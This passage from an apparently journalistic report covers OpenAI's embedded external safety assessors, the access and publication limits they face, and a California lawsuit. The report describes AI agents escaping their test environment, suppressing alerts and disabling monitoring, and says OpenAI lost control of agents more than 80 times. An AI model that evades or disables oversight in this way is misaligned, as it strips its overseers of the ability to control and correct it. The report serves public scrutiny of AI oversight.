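Korbak and Balesni had both worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals to pull back from METR. OpenAI did not end the relationship. On 16 November, its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the four organisations that would work inside the company.

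OpenAI said the assessors would receive "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code, training data and versions of models saved during training, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The four arrangements differ considerably:

| Assessor | What it will examine | Terms and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI chooses which staff they may interview and can withhold information for security and other reasons |
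| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and later its monitoring | METR sets its own priorities within that run; the scope is narrower than it had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December, with a handful of models; OpenAI decides on requests for more access |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish findings |

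Reinforcement learning means training a model by rewarding it for good results. OpenAI wrote that it "intends" to conduct METR's two assessments and had only preliminarily agreed to the second, on monitoring. METR's access therefore formally continued, but it was less certain than it would appear from a list of four signed partners.

The clearest evidence on whether OpenAI had kept Altman's pledge comes from Transluce, one of the assessors. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* said that its access would include information outsiders had not generally seen, but was "not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access". Transluce had negotiated the terms and had no obvious reason to play down its own project.

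Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None would have access to OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. Without it, an assessor would struggle to learn about a problem that nobody had written up in a formal document. If an employee not on Apollo's approved list contacts its team, the team must bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

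OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It said assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, wrote that they would have deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. This may be true, but "deep access to some" tools is a smaller promise than Altman's.

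There are good reasons for some limits. Reuters reported in October that AI companies worry evaluators will carry trade secrets to competitors, and evaluators such as METR work with several labs. But this was equally true when Altman made the pledge on 12 September. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors and called the research valuable, but noted that OpenAI had cited its commitments under a White House accord rather than Altman's pledge. He thought the programme might well satisfy the accord.

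By December 2026, OpenAI had brought in outside assessors but had not given them the access Altman promised. OpenAI and Transluce plan to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, but they have not settled the details.

### What the assessors may publish

Evaluators also need to be able to tell the public about the problems they find. METR and Redwood had tested such an arrangement from 21 July to 11 August, separately from the Hugging Face inquiry, when each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. They found several new weaknesses, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI said it had since fixed all the weaknesses that affected the safeguards it was using, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

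OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary in October. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose anything it removed, so readers could not tell whether the summary was missing a minor technical detail or an important finding.

The November terms are better in this respect. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls Apollo's right to describe the conditions and limits of its work an essential part of the agreement. Transluce will report which requests for access OpenAI refused, and will give an unredacted version of its findings to the Safety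 and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI for the pilot.

Transluce will test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it is not allowed to publish results about such models. Outsiders know least about these models, and Axios reported in November that staff were concerned about unreleased models. The public would learn of a serious fault in an internal model only if OpenAI or the committee chose to disclose it.

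Under the second restriction, Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer told Apollo that hundreds of colleagues could copy an unreleased model, much as Saunders told the Senate about GPT-4, and OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could not publish the claim without independent proof. It could report that OpenAI had declined to confirm something and explain how this limited its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but it also means the programme is not a substitute for employees who are free to speak.

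### California's lawsuit

In an October essay in *The Atlantic*, David Robinson criticised OpenAI's approach to safety as reactive. Testing that general judgement would require knowing when OpenAI learned of each danger and when it acted on it. The summer's monitoring review is a weak example of a reactive approach. OpenAI was expanding its monitoring system during the review, after the Hugging Face attack, and it repaired weaknesses after the evaluators found them, but companies commission such reviews to find weaknesses they have missed.

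California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November, the day the company announced its assessors. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he makes the more specific allegation that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents were escaping from their test environment before the Hugging Face attack, while assuring the public that it tested under strict controls and constant oversight. That assurance would be much harder to defend if staff had reported the signs and managers had carried on than if nobody had noticed them.

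Bonta wrote that OpenAI had told his office it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If his account is accurate, OpenAI has admitted to that figure. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) explained that the incidents were not 80 separate confirmed cyberattacks. Bonta wants the court to order changes at the company, make it give up profits from the alleged misconduct and fine each defendant $2,500 for every violation proven at trial.

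OpenAI's spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab had identified. He said that since the attack OpenAI had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand and correct its models' behaviour, including by publishing technical and independent reports. The reply is partly fair, since Anthropic disclosed similar incidents, but other labs' problems don't affect whether OpenAI described its own testing accurately.

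Bonta also cited two of OpenAI's own disclosures, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). In early October, the company reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. About a month later, it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. These disclosures support the three researchers' warnings about monitoring, whatever the reason for their dismissal.

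The dismissals prompted twenty House Democrats to write to Altman, asking him to protect whistleblowers. Bonta's lawsuit is about the testing of models, not the dismissals. If the case reaches trial, Korbak and Balesni would be obvious witnesses, because they investigated the Hugging Face attack from inside OpenAI and could testify about what the company knew.
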